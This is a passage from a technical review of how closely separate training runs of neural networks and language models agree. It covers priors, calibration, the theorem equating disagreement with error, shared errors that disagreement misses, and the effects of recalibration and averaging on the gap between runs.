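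Networks apply what they learn from one context to others. How they generalise depends on the prior, so the prior may matter most where the text provides few direct examples. Fehlauer and colleagues found that their runs were further apart on rare tokens at the end of training than at the start, which would fit this explanation, though they varied the seed rather than the prior.

A second reason is misspecification, where the true distribution lies outside the model family. Suppose that heads and tails strictly alternate. The first two coin learners both assume that the order of tosses is uninformative, so both approach a probability of 0.5 for heads. They agree, even though the correct probability is always 0 or 1. A learner whose prior allows each toss to depend on the previous one would soon give probabilities close to 0 and 1. It would then differ from the others by almost 0.5 on every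 toss, and more data would not narrow the gap.

Misspecification can cause lasting disagreement between model families, while runs within one family share the same error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the loss due to a family's limited capacity "invisible", because disagreement among models from that family cannot reveal it.

In many standard statistical models, even misspecified ones, the posterior concentrates on the best approximation in the model family as data accumulates. Its variance falls in inverse proportion to the number of independent observations. Spread behaves like a variance and should fall in the same way, but in the byte-level models of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues it soon stopped changing much. They point out that the theory's assumptions do not hold for neural networks, in which many different sets of weights compute the same function.

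### Networks trained to have a chosen prior

The most direct way to study the effect of a prior is to give a network a known one. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023) attempts this with meta-learning, in which a network trains on many tasks so that it learns new ones more easily. The prior covers formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as "one or more copies of AB". It gives higher probability to languages with simpler definitions.

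In each round, a program sampled a language from this prior and trained a copy of the network on some of its strings. It then tested the copy on other strings from the same language and adjusted the original network's starting weights so that a future copy would learn the language better. The networks were LSTMs, an older architecture that processes text one token at a time. McCoy and Griffiths report that the method worked less well with transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

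The network learned 56 formal languages it had not practised on, using about as few examples for each as a Bayesian model built for the task. A standard network with the same architecture needed about ten times as many. McCoy and Griffiths then trained both kinds of network on 8.5 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children. They measured perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average loss in bits per word, so lower is better.

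| Share of the English text | Hidden units | Perplexity, standard | Perplexity, chosen prior | Difference in loss, bits per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/32 | 64 | 57.4 | 51.2 | 0.165 |
| 1/2 | 1,024 | 23.4 | 22.7 | 0.044 |
| All | 1,024 | 19.75 | 19.67 | 0.006 |

For the larger network, doubling the data removed most of the prior's effect on loss, as one would expect from the coin example. But large networks trained on very little English gained almost nothing from the chosen prior. McCoy and Griffiths suggest that these networks needed more English text to adapt weights set for formal languages.

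Networks with a small difference in average loss can also differ more widely in particular predictions. The prior included a rule for repeating a string, and after training on all of the English text, the networks with this prior still responded more strongly to repetition than the standard networks. When a sentence followed a copy of itself, its perplexity fell further in the networks with the prior. These networks were also more accurate in most tests of deeply nested phrases. With those tests removed, the two kinds of network scored almost the same on one set of sentence pairs, 0.733 against 0.732.

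*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) questions whether these networks have a Bayesian prior at all. It argues that a prior is a distribution over hypotheses and normally forms part of what learning optimises, whereas meta-learning only supplies better starting weights. McCoy and Griffiths had limited training on each formal language to between 6 and 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues extended it to 55 passes, the networks overfitted in all 56 languages, which a Bayesian learner would normally resist. Their loss on the training strings kept falling while their loss on new strings rose.

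Well and colleagues also tested the language of strings with *n* As followed by *n* Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with *n* up to 16, the network scored perfectly on the measure McCoy and Griffiths used, which considers only the 25 most frequent strings. But it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to *n* = 38, whereas the Bayesian model had learned the rule for every length.

Stopping early favours weights close to the starting point, so it could be seen as a kind of prior. However, Well and colleagues argue that the mathematical support for this view covers only a special case of linear regression, and that nothing guarantees that the resulting prior matches the intended one.

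*Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) offers another explanation. It reports that practising on one formal language could help as much as practising on 5,000, provided the language encouraged the network to develop a useful mechanism such as a counter. The networks may therefore have acquired tools for processing strings instead of a preference for simple languages. McCoy and Griffiths's experiments still show that different starting weights can change predictions after training on the same English text, but they do not show that the chosen prior caused the change.

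Bayesian adapters are a way to use explicit priors with larger language models. They estimate a distribution over the small LoRA matrices added in fine-tuning instead of a single set of values. As Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note, these methods build on one pretrained model. The priors cover only the adapter's weights, so varying these priors cannot show how much the probabilities would change under a different prior for pretraining.

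### Training towards a single posterior

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" as a safer alternative to AI agents. Unlike ordinary pretraining, its training explicitly targets a posterior, in which the probability of a theory given the data should be proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the data under the theory. A second component, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging over whatever the question leaves unspecified.

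The proposed training method uses GFlowNets, which are networks that learn to sample objects in proportion to a given score. Bengio and colleagues state that when the training loss is exactly zero, the network gives the desired conditional probabilities, and that this solution is unique. The exceptions are cases where the conditional probability is undefined, such as when conditioning on an event with probability zero, but they consider these cases avoidable.

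Two models trained with the same prior and data would agree on every question with a defined answer if both reached zero loss. The same holds for ordinary pretraining at its optimum, but only with a prohibitive amount of text. In the Scientist AI design, the posterior depends only on the prior and the available data, and the system can generate as many synthetic training examples as it needs to approximate that posterior. The remaining obstacle is how closely a real network can approach zero loss. Agreement at zero loss doesn't show that two imperfectly trained networks would give similar probabilities.

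The result also assumes a fixed prior. Two perfectly trained systems with different priors, like the two coin learners, would each have a unique posterior, but their posteriors would differ.

### Separating the prior from the seed

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the prior on agreement between runs. McCoy and Griffiths repeated their training up to 40 times but report the range of the runs' scores, which does not show whether the runs gave similar probabilities. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the spread between models with different architectures, but those models could also differ in their data or training procedure.

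The Pythia models come closer to a controlled comparison, because they were trained on the same corpus and differ in size, which is a difference in architecture. Kishino and colleagues estimate that the models with 410 million and one billion weights are more than twice as far apart as two 410-million-weight models trained with different seeds. However, the larger model also predicts text better, so part of the difference is due to accuracy.

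Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective that pushed the members of an ensemble to disagree. Spread rose at every model size, but the individual models became worse, which cancelled most of the benefit to the ensemble. The objective can therefore alter agreement, but the penalty is not a prior in the usual sense because it depends on what the other models predict.

A cleaner experiment would train several runs under each of two priors, for example with two strengths of weight decay, keep everything else the same, and compare the groups' average predictions. Suppose the runs in one group gave a claim probabilities of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, and those in the other gave 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70. The averages would be 0.70 and 0.60, so the estimated effect of the prior would be 0.10. With only one run from each group, the estimate could be anything from −0.10 to 0.30, depending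 on the seeds.

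## What agreement and disagreement say about error

When two models give opposite answers to a yes/no question, exactly one of them is wrong. Agreement is less conclusive, because models trained on the same text can make the same mistake. Estimating the error rate from the disagreement rate requires an assumption about calibration, and that assumption tends to fail on the questions where the models disagree most.

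### Two calibrated models that conflict

Calibration does not stop two models from contradicting each other. Suppose 50 of 100 claims are true, and models B and C each give a probability of 0.9 to 50 claims and 0.1 to the other 50, as follows:

| Number of claims | Model B | Model C | Number true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 40 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

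Of the 50 claims that B rates at 0.9, 45 (90%) are true, and of the 50 that it rates at 0.1, 5 (10%) are true. The same holds for C, so both models are calibrated even though they conflict on 20 claims.

On those 20 claims, each model gives confident probabilities but is right only half the time. On the other 80, every claim it rates 0.9 is true and every claim it rates 0.1 is false, which brings its overall accuracy to 90%. Someone who had only model B could not tell which claims were among the 20. Comparing B's ratings with C's identifies them, so disagreement can locate errors that checking either model's calibration would miss.

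Agreement indicates that an answer is correct in this example only because every error is on a claim the models disagree about. If C were a copy of B, the two models would agree on all 100 claims and both be wrong about the same 10. Their calibration and accuracy would be the same as before.

### When disagreement equals error

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, proved that the expected disagreement between two runs equals their expected error rate if the ensemble of all possible runs is calibrated. In this theorem, each run gives one answer to each question rather than a probability, and the ensemble is the share of all possible runs that give each answer. The ensemble is calibrated if "yes" is correct for 70% of the questions to which 70% of the runs answer "yes", and the same holds for every other percentage.

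The proof for yes-or-no questions starts with those to which a share q of the runs answers "yes". Two independent runs disagree if the first answers "yes" and the second "no", or the reverse. Each case has probability q(1 − q), so the expected disagreement is 2q(1 − q).

Calibration means that "yes" is correct for a share q of the same questions, where a share 1 − q of the runs is wrong, and "no" is correct for the rest, where a share q of the runs is wrong. The expected error rate is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q), the same as the expected disagreement rate. Because the two rates are equal for every value of q, their averages over all questions are also equal.

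In a calibrated ensemble, the correct answers are distributed like the answers of one more run, so on average a run differs from the truth as often as it differs from another run. For example, if 80% of the runs answer "yes" to each question in a group, two runs disagree at a rate of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Calibration means that "yes" is correct for 80% of these questions. A run's error rate is 0.2 on those questions and 0.8 on the rest, which averages to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The disagreement and error rates match for the group, but not for each question in it.

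With more than two answers, both rates become the sum of q(1 − q) over the answers. If 70%, 20% and 10% of the runs choose three different answers, the sum is 0.21 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.46.

Models B and C are consistent with the theorem even though they disagree on 20% of claims and each errs on only 10%. Suppose a training recipe produces B half the time and C half the time. Claims that all, half or none of the runs rate as true are then true 100%, 50% and 0% of the time, respectively, so the ensemble is calibrated. Two independent runs produce different models only half the time, so they disagree on 10% of claims on average, which equals each model's error rate.

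If the recipe always produced B, all runs would rate the same 50 claims as true, and 10% of those claims would be false. The runs would never disagree, but their error rate would be 10%. Each run's probabilities would still be calibrated, but the ensemble of answers would not be. The theorem depends on how answers vary across runs, so calibrating each run separately does not guarantee that it applies.

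### How closely trained networks follow the rule

The theorem explains why two networks trained on separate samples disagree about as often as each is wrong, a pattern Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal reported in 2020. Jiang and colleagues found that networks trained on the same data disagree nearly as much, though one would expect them to disagree much less. The table gives averages over 100 image classifiers in each group, trained on 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten categories.

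| What differed between the networks | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the data | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training photographs | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Training photographs and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |

Disagreement between networks trained on the same data underestimated their error by about a tenth. In other settings, the error was up to 1.3 times the disagreement. Disagreement still tracked the small changes in error caused by changing a network's width, depth or batch size, and it could be measured without knowing the correct answers.

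With two answers, some algebra shows why error can exceed disagreement. If a share q of the runs answers "yes" but "yes" is correct for a share t of those questions, then

error − disagreement = (q − t)(2q − 1)

Error exceeds disagreement when the share of runs that give the majority answer is larger than the probability that this answer is correct. For example, when 80% of the runs answer "yes" and "yes" is correct 75% of the time, error exceeds disagreement by 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. Runs with the same training data may well have such oversized majorities, because they all learn the peculiarities of one sample. The measurements fit this explanation, since the calibration error of the ensemble was about 0.10 for runs on the same data and under 0.05 for runs on different data.

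Jiang and colleagues also proved that the gap between error and disagreement cannot exceed this calibration error. This limit is loose, since the observed gap for runs on the same data was only about 0.03.

All of these networks classify images. The available comparisons for language are rougher. The RoBERTa models fine-tuned on COPA, the test about causes and effects, were wrong on 27% of questions and disagreed on 32%, but some of those fine-tuning runs had probably failed. Disagreement in multiple-choice answers has not yet been shown to match error for language models pretrained from different seeds, such as the PolyPythias.

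### Differences in test scores

Calibration also predicts how much the scores of equally good runs will differ. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, proved that if a recipe for a two-answer task produces a calibrated ensemble, then on a test of n questions

expected variance of the error rate = e/(2n) + (1 − 1/n)V

Here e is the average error rate. V is the variance that would remain if the runs were tested on unlimited similar questions, so it measures real differences in quality between them.

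The first term follows from the argument above. When a share q of the runs answers "yes" to a question, whether a run errs is like a biased coin toss, with variance q(1 − q) whichever answer is correct. The average error on such questions is 2q(1 − q), so the variance per question is half the error rate. Averaging over n questions divides this variance by n.

For an error rate of 10% and a test of 1,000 questions, the first term is 0.1/2,000, or 0.00005, which gives a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. Scores of 89.5% and 90.5% from two runs would therefore not show that one run was better.

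Jordan trained 60,000 small networks on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. After full training, their mean accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart. The standard deviation was 0.15 points on the test set, but he estimated that it would be only 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of new images. The quarter of runs that scored highest on one half of the test images were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

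The networks' errors on different images were almost independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would have classified both correctly, and 21.83% did. Nearly independent errors explain how runs can have almost equal accuracy while disagreeing about many individual questions, as the PolyPythias do.

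Fine-tuned language models can vary far more than this. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, which tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing. The scores of the smaller model, BERT-Base, had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but nearly all of the variation came from the limited number of test questions. With unlimited questions, the estimated standard deviation was 0.21 points. For BERT-Large, the standard deviation was 2.24 points on the actual test and an estimated 2.08 points with unlimited questions. Some BERT-Large runs really were worse than others, so choosing the run with the best validation score would help. For BERT-Base, the run with the best validation score would mostly have been lucky.

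Real differences also appeared when the test data were unlike the training data. Among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the estimated standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same objects.

### Where calibration fails

*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) objects that using the theorem to estimate error without labels is circular. The estimate is reliable only if the ensemble is calibrated on the new questions, and checking its calibration requires the correct answers. Anyone who has those answers can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem in the final version of their paper.

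An ensemble calibrated on familiar questions may not stay calibrated on new ones. Kirsch and Gal tested 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, starting with the images on which the networks disagreed least and gradually adding more contested ones. All three of their measures of calibration error rose as they did so, both on CIFAR-10's own test images and on CINIC-10, which adds images from another source. Calibration was also worse overall on CINIC-10. The theorem's calibration condition therefore fails most on contested and unfamiliar inputs, where an estimate of the error would be most useful.

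An example adapted from their paper shows how large the resulting mistake can be. Suppose 80% of the runs answer "yes" to each question in a group, but "yes" is correct for only 30% of the questions. The runs' answers look the same as in the calibrated case, so disagreement is still 0.32, but the error rate is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62.

In the experiment, however, the gap between error and disagreement levelled off while calibration got worse, and error rose almost in proportion to disagreement. Kirsch and Gal conclude that the regularity is real but that the proposed calibration measures do not explain it. One possible reason is that calibration error counts deviations in both directions as positive, while in the gap an excess of error on some questions can offset a shortfall on others.

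Results on unfamiliar data were mixed in the original study too. Jiang and colleagues used pictures of seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. When they fine-tuned pretrained networks on one style and tested them on another, disagreement roughly equalled error for most pairs of styles. The exceptions were networks fine-tuned on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks fine-tuned on sketches and tested on photographs, and there is no way to identify such exceptions in advance from the networks' answers.

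Another limitation for the study of runs is that the theorem applies to any source of varying answers, including a single model whose replies are random draws. If a calibrated model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 on each of a set of questions, two sampled replies to the same question conflict 32% of the time, and a sampled reply is wrong 32% of the time. Kirsch and Gal therefore describe the disagreement rate as a measure of total uncertainty. It combines the uncertainty that every run expresses with the differences between runs, and BALD and the spread are meant to isolate those differences.

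### Errors that all runs share

Probabilities allow a more exact account of what disagreement misses. Let L be the average loss of the runs, L(pool) the loss of their geometric pool, and E the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have. Subtracting and adding L(pool) gives the split that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use:

L − E = [L − L(pool)] + [L(pool) − E]

The left side is the reducible loss. The first bracket is the spread, and the second is the error that remains after pooling the runs, which is the sense in which they share it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call these parts visible and invisible.

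Consider two runs that give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, in a context where "yes" is the right continuation either 80% or 50% of the time:

| True frequency of "yes" | Average reducible loss | Spread | Pool's remaining loss | Share revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.098 bits | 0.097 bits | 0.001 bits | 99% |
| 50% | 0.383 bits | 0.097 bits | 0.286 bits | 25% |

The runs give the same probabilities in both rows, so their spread is the same. When the true frequency is 80%, it is close to the pooled probability of 0.79, and the disagreement accounts for nearly all of the error. When it is 50%, both runs are too high, and three quarters of the error does not show up in their disagreement. The spread is a lower limit on the average reducible loss but sets no upper limit.

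Models can be well calibrated and still share errors. If a model ignored context and always gave each token its overall frequency, it would be perfectly calibrated and all its runs would agree, but they would use none of the information in the context about the next token. Language models are close to calibrated in their next-token probabilities. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recalibrated 45 checkpoints from four public families, the loss on new text fell by less than 0.34%. Most of the pool's remaining error therefore comes from all the runs failing to use information in the context.

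Larger models have less of both kinds of error, but the kind that doesn't show up as disagreement between models falls faster. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted a separate power law to each kind, and the last column follows from the difference between the two exponents.

| Family | Exponent of spread | Exponent of the pool's remaining loss | Growth in the ratio of spread to remaining loss, for ten times the weights |
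|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.200 | 0.285 | 1.22 |
| DataDecide, C4 | 0.162 | 0.240 | 1.20 |
| DataDecide, Dolma | 0.152 | 0.256 | 1.27 |
| Qwen | 0.118 | 0.276 | 1.44 |
| Delphi | 0.200 | 0.326 | 1.34 |
| Byte-level models | 0.082 | 0.170 | 1.22 |

The paper is inconsistent about Pythia. Its fit of the spread alone gives an exponent of 0.138, which would make the ratio grow by a factor of 1.40. In either case, the share of error that disagreement reveals rises slowly with size. If the share were 20% at one size, it would be between 23% and 26% with ten times as many weights.

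This trend depends on E, which nobody can measure directly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use a central estimate of 0.317 nats per byte and a range from 0.260 to 0.334. Suppose a small model has an average loss of 0.55 and a spread of 0.030, and a larger one has 0.45 and 0.020. (These four figures are invented.) The revealed share then depends on E as follows:

| Irreducible loss, nats per byte | Small model | Larger model |
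|---|---|---|
| 0.260 | 10.3% | 10.5% |
| 0.317 | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| 0.334 | 13.9% | 17.2% |

With the lowest estimate, the share hardly rises. The form of the law is uncertain too. If the total reducible loss followed a power law, rather than its two parts each following one, the revealed share would eventually exceed 100%, which is impossible, so that law would have to break down at some size. Both versions fit the existing models about equally well.

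A second method avoids E by comparing each model with a much larger one, such as the 30-billion-weight MPT-30B for Pythia. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use the KL divergence from the large model to the small one to estimate the small model's reducible loss in each context. The revealed share again rose overall with size in all five families they tested. For the larger public models, spread was also better than a single model's entropy at identifying the contexts with the most reducible loss. This is good evidence that disagreement helps to locate errors, but the method misses errors that the small and large models share.

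Some false beliefs affect neither the spread between runs nor the reducible loss. Reducible loss measures how far a model's predictions are from the distribution of the text, and the text may be wrong about the world. If documents credited a book to the wrong author, runs that predicted them perfectly would all repeat the error, with zero spread and zero reducible loss.

Comparing models from different developers may reveal more of the errors that models trained with the same recipe share. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues compared replies from five older chat models with seven to nine billion weights, each from a different company. They measured how much more each model's replies resembled one another than they resembled the other models' replies. Among the 5% of cases in which a model's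 replies were most alike, this gap was significantly larger for wrong answers than for right ones. The gap was most informative for tasks with a single correct answer, such as factual questions and translation.

This result is for models from different companies, and it does not show that comparing reruns of one training recipe would reveal the same errors. Hamidieh and colleagues point out that nearly identical models will disagree little even when all of them are wrong, which is a reason to expect comparing reruns to reveal fewer errors.

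### Shrinking disagreement in larger models

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, is more pessimistic about size, arguing that disagreement "collapses" as models grow and so increasingly understates how uncertain one should be.

He starts by comparing ensembles. Suppose half of all runs give a claim a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1. The standard deviation between runs is then 0.4. It falls to 0.1 for averages over 16 independent runs and to 0.05 for averages over 64. Large ensembles therefore all give the claim a probability near 0.5, and they agree closely even though the individual runs contain no more information about it than before. The uncertainty that appeared as disagreement between single runs now appears in the averaged probability itself.

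In one demonstration, Kirsch fitted networks to four noisy points on a sine curve and compared ten ensembles of equal size. As the ensembles grew from one member to 64, the disagreement between them almost vanished, even far from the four points, where the networks had no data. In another, he divided 24 image classifiers into ensembles of one to twelve members. As these ensembles grew, they disagreed less on unfamiliar images, and their disagreement became somewhat less useful for telling those images from familiar ones.

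Kirsch suggests that one wide network may act like such an ensemble, because it averages over many internal units. He trained ten networks at each of several widths to recognise handwritten digits. Wider networks disagreed less, both on digits and on pictures of clothing, which they had not been trained on, but their accuracy stayed about the same. He also selected ten subsets of the weights in a single wide network. These smaller networks disagreed with one another nearly as much as ten separately trained wide networks did. He says this is consistent with his explanation but does not prove it.

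The language-model results also show disagreement falling with size, but they lead to a different conclusion about how it relates to error. In the digit experiment, disagreement fell while accuracy hardly changed, so it became a poorer guide to the amount of error. The fitted laws for the Delphi language models imply that ten times as many weights remove 37% of the spread but 53% of the pool's remaining loss, which is the error that disagreement does not reveal. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that Kirsch did not take the decline in remaining loss into account. His experiments included no language models, so for language models the evidence favours a slow decline in disagreement and, less certainly, a slow rise in the share of error that it reveals.

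Disagreement can rank inputs usefully even when it is low. In the digit experiment, it became slightly better at separating clothing from digits as the networks widened, although its average level fell. A fixed threshold, such as treating any spread below 0.01 bits as safe, would therefore mean different things for models of different sizes.

### What follows from agreement alone

Two runs that disagree on a share d of yes/no questions have an average error rate of at least d/2, whether or not they are calibrated. Models B and C disagree on 20% of claims and have 10% error each, which is exactly this minimum. Disagreement doesn't give a similarly useful upper limit. If two runs agree on 95% of questions, their average error rate could be anywhere from 2.5%, if every shared answer is right, to 97.5%, if every shared answer is wrong. A calibrated ensemble would have an expected error rate equal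 to the expected disagreement, or about 5% here.

Adding more runs does little to reduce shared errors. In a hypothetical example, the training text misleads every run on 5% of questions, and each run independently errs on 2% of the rest. A single run is then wrong 6.9% of the time. When ten runs all give the same answer, that answer is still wrong 6.1% of the time, because their agreement rules out most of the independent errors but none of the shared ones.

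When runs of the same training recipe agree closely, another run would probably give a similar answer. Checking whether that answer is true requires evidence from outside the runs, such as a sample of questions with known answers. If 300 randomly chosen answers on which the runs agree all prove correct, the error rate among such answers is below 1% with 95% confidence, provided later questions are of the same kind.

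## What recalibration, averaging and reconciliation do to disagreement

After training, recalibration adjusts each run's probabilities to match observed frequencies, averaging pools the probabilities of several runs, and reconciliation uses known answers to settle the questions on which two models conflict. Recalibration has little effect on base models, and it can narrow the gap between two runs just by making both less confident. Averaging and reconciliation reduce disagreement more reliably, but neither removes errors that all the runs share.

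### Three methods of recalibration

For a yes/no question, temperature scaling divides the log-odds of the model's probability by a single number, T, and converts the result back to a probability. A researcher chooses T by trying different values on questions with known answers and keeping the one with the lowest average loss. If run A gives "yes" 0.9 and run B gives it 0.6, their log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41. With T = 2, these become 1.10 and 0.20, which correspond to probabilities of 0.75 and 0.55. The gap between the runs shrinks from 0.30 to 0.20 without any new information about the question. Each run's more probable answer always stays the same, so temperature scaling cannot change the disagreement rate.

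Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by *a* and then adds a second number, *b*, so it can also correct a general tendency to answer "yes" too often. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.3, run A's 0.9 becomes 0.69 and run B's 0.6 becomes 0.48. This changes run B's answer from "yes" to "no", so Platt scaling can create or remove disagreements between answers.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher original probability should never lead to a lower corrected one. Suppose a model gave five claims probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and the first and third turned out to be false and the others true. The method starts with the outcomes in that order (0, 1, 0, 1, 1) and averages neighbouring values wherever they fall. The second and third values fall from 1 to 0, so both become 0.5. The result, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, never falls, so the method stops. Real applications need far more than five claims,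 but the example shows the method's characteristic steps. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 both become 0.5, while 0.6 and 0.7, which were closer together, become 0.5 and 1.

### When recalibration narrows the gap

Fitting a temperature separately to each run can move the two runs' probabilities closer together or further apart:

| Situation | T for each run | Before | After | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
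| One run is overconfident | 2 and 1 | 0.90, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.15 → 0 |
| Both are overconfident | 2 and 2 | 0.90, 0.60 | 0.75, 0.55 | 0.30 → 0.20 |
| Both are overconfident and nearly certain | 2 and 2 | 0.99, 0.999 | 0.91, 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.06 |
| Both are underconfident | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.10 → 0.20 |
| One is overconfident overall, but they agree here | 2 and 1 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.67, 0.80 | 0 → 0.13 |

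Recalibrating each run separately helps most when the runs rank claims the same way and differ mainly in confidence, as in the first row. It cannot help with models B and C from the 100-claim example. Both are already calibrated, but for 20 claims, half of which are true, one model gives 0.9 and the other gives 0.1. Models with similar calibration errors can also disagree. Two classifiers from Watson-Daniels and colleagues had calibration errors of 17% and 16% but put the same case's risk at 9.3% and 40%.

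A smaller gap after recalibration may reflect lower sharpness, which is how close the probabilities are to 0 or 1. A temperature of 1,000 would bring runs A and B within 0.001 of each other by moving both almost to 0.5. Agreement should therefore be compared at equal sharpness. One way is to divide the gap in log-odds by the standard deviation of the log-odds across questions. If that deviation is 2, the ratio for A and B is 1.79/2, or 0.90. Halving all the log-odds halves both numbers, so the ratio stays at 0.90 and shows no improvement. In the first row of the table, by contrast, the runs differed in sharpness before recalibration, and removing that difference makes them agree.

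### Little to gain in base models

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested recalibration on 45 base models. They fitted each correction on half of 96 recent web texts, scored it on the other half and then swapped the halves. The simplest correction applied Platt scaling, which has two parameters, to the probability of the most probable token and rescaled the other probabilities so that the total remained 1. Its effect on the loss ranged from a 0.003% increase to a 0.044% reduction. More flexible corrections, which adjusted the whole distribution and used additional texts for fitting, reduced the loss by less than 0.34%.

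These tests imply that recalibration would hardly change agreement between runs, although they measured only loss. When T minimises loss on the fitting data, the drop in that loss equals the average KL divergence from the rescaled predictions to the original ones. For example, if a run always gives "yes" 0.9 and is right 75% of the time, rescaling to 0.75 lowers its loss by 0.133 bits, and the KL divergence is also 0.133 bits. A tiny drop in loss therefore means the predictions hardly moved. For the Pythia model with 410 million weights, temperature scaling lowered loss by about 0.0001 bits per byte, while the KL divergence between two such runs is about 0.09. Because KL grows with the square of the distance, rescaling moves a run by roughly 3% of its distance from another run.

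A small gain from recalibration doesn't prove that a model is perfectly calibrated, because the correction may be unable to express the form of the error. Flexible corrections can also overfit. In an earlier test, a small neural network fitted to the predictions of the 70-million-weight Pythia model raised that model's loss on new text by more than a fifth. Fitting such a correction separately to each run could easily make the runs' predictions disagree more.

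The results also cover only next-token predictions on web text. Chat models have larger calibration errors to correct, since Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning breaks the match between probability and accuracy. If two chat models are overconfident, recalibration may bring their probabilities closer together without making them rank claims more similarly.

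### Preferences for answer labels

A model may give extra probability to a label such as "yes" or "A" whatever the question is. Contextual calibration estimates this bias by replacing the question with a meaningless input, such as "N/A", and recording the probability the model gives each label. It then divides the model's label probabilities for a real question by these values and rescales the results to sum to one.

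Suppose run A gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on a real question and 0.8 on "N/A". Its odds of "yes" are 9 to 1 on the question and 4 to 1 on "N/A". Dividing the first by the second gives corrected odds of 2.25, a probability of 0.69. If run B gives "yes" 0.6 on the question and 0.4 on "N/A", its corrected odds are 1.5/0.667, also 2.25. The corrected runs agree exactly because their disagreement came entirely from different biases for or against "yes".

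The correction can also widen the gap. If run A gave 0.5 on "N/A" and run B gave 0.8, run A's probability would stay at 0.9 and run B's would fall to 0.27. The method subtracts a constant for each run from the log-odds of its answers, so it is like Platt scaling with *a* fixed at 1 and *b* estimated without known answers. It therefore brings runs closer only to the extent that they differ by a constant, and differences in what they have learned about particular questions remain.

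The choice of meaningless input is somewhat arbitrary, so later methods use random words from the task's own texts or average the model's probabilities over a batch of real questions. Batch averaging has a weakness when the true answers are unbalanced. If "yes" is correct for 80% of a batch, a correction that moves every run's average to 50% may increase agreement while making all the runs less accurate.

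One could measure the correction's effect on agreement by applying it to several runs with different pretraining seeds and comparing the gaps between their log-odds before and after. Higher average accuracy would not show that agreement had improved, because two runs can both become more accurate while their log-odds move further apart.

### Averaging several runs

Arithmetic and geometric pools are close when the runs roughly agree (0.75 and 0.79 for runs A and B), but differ more when one run is nearly certain. If run B gave "yes" a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.6, the arithmetic pool would be 0.45 and the geometric pool 0.09. A single very confident run can therefore dominate a geometric pool, which is useful if its confidence is justified but harmful otherwise.

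Averaging makes the result depend less on chance in training, because the variance of an average of S independent runs is the variance of a single run divided by S. For small differences, KL divergence falls in the same proportion. Two training runs of the 410-million-weight Pythia model differ by about 0.09 bits per byte, so two ensembles of eight separate runs each would differ by about 0.011. This calculation assumes that the runs are fully independent, which versions fine-tuned from one base model are not.

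Averaging also improves accuracy, but with diminishing returns. Averaging S runs achieves a share 1 − 1/S of the largest possible reduction in loss, which is half for two runs, two thirds for three and 90% for ten. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues pooled the eight stable Pythia runs with 410 million weights and got a loss of 0.562 nats per byte, against an average of 0.588 for the individual runs.

The average of two calibrated models need not be calibrated. Averaging B and C gives 0.5 on the 20 disputed claims, half of which are true, but it also gives 0.9 on 40 claims that are all true and 0.1 on 40 that are all false. The mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0) falls from 0.090 for either model to 0.058 for the average. Recalibrating the average on these claims would move 0.9 to 1 and 0.1 to 0, lowering the error to 0.050. Recalibrating B and C before averaging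 would change nothing because they are already calibrated, so it makes sense to recalibrate after averaging.

### Several small models or one large one

The same compute could instead train one larger model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compare an ensemble of S models, each with N weights, to a larger model in two ways. In the first, the larger model has S times as many weights as each ensemble member and trains on the same data, so it takes about as much compute to train and run as the ensemble. In the second, they match only the training compute, which is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. The larger model then has √S times as many weights and trains on √S times as much data.

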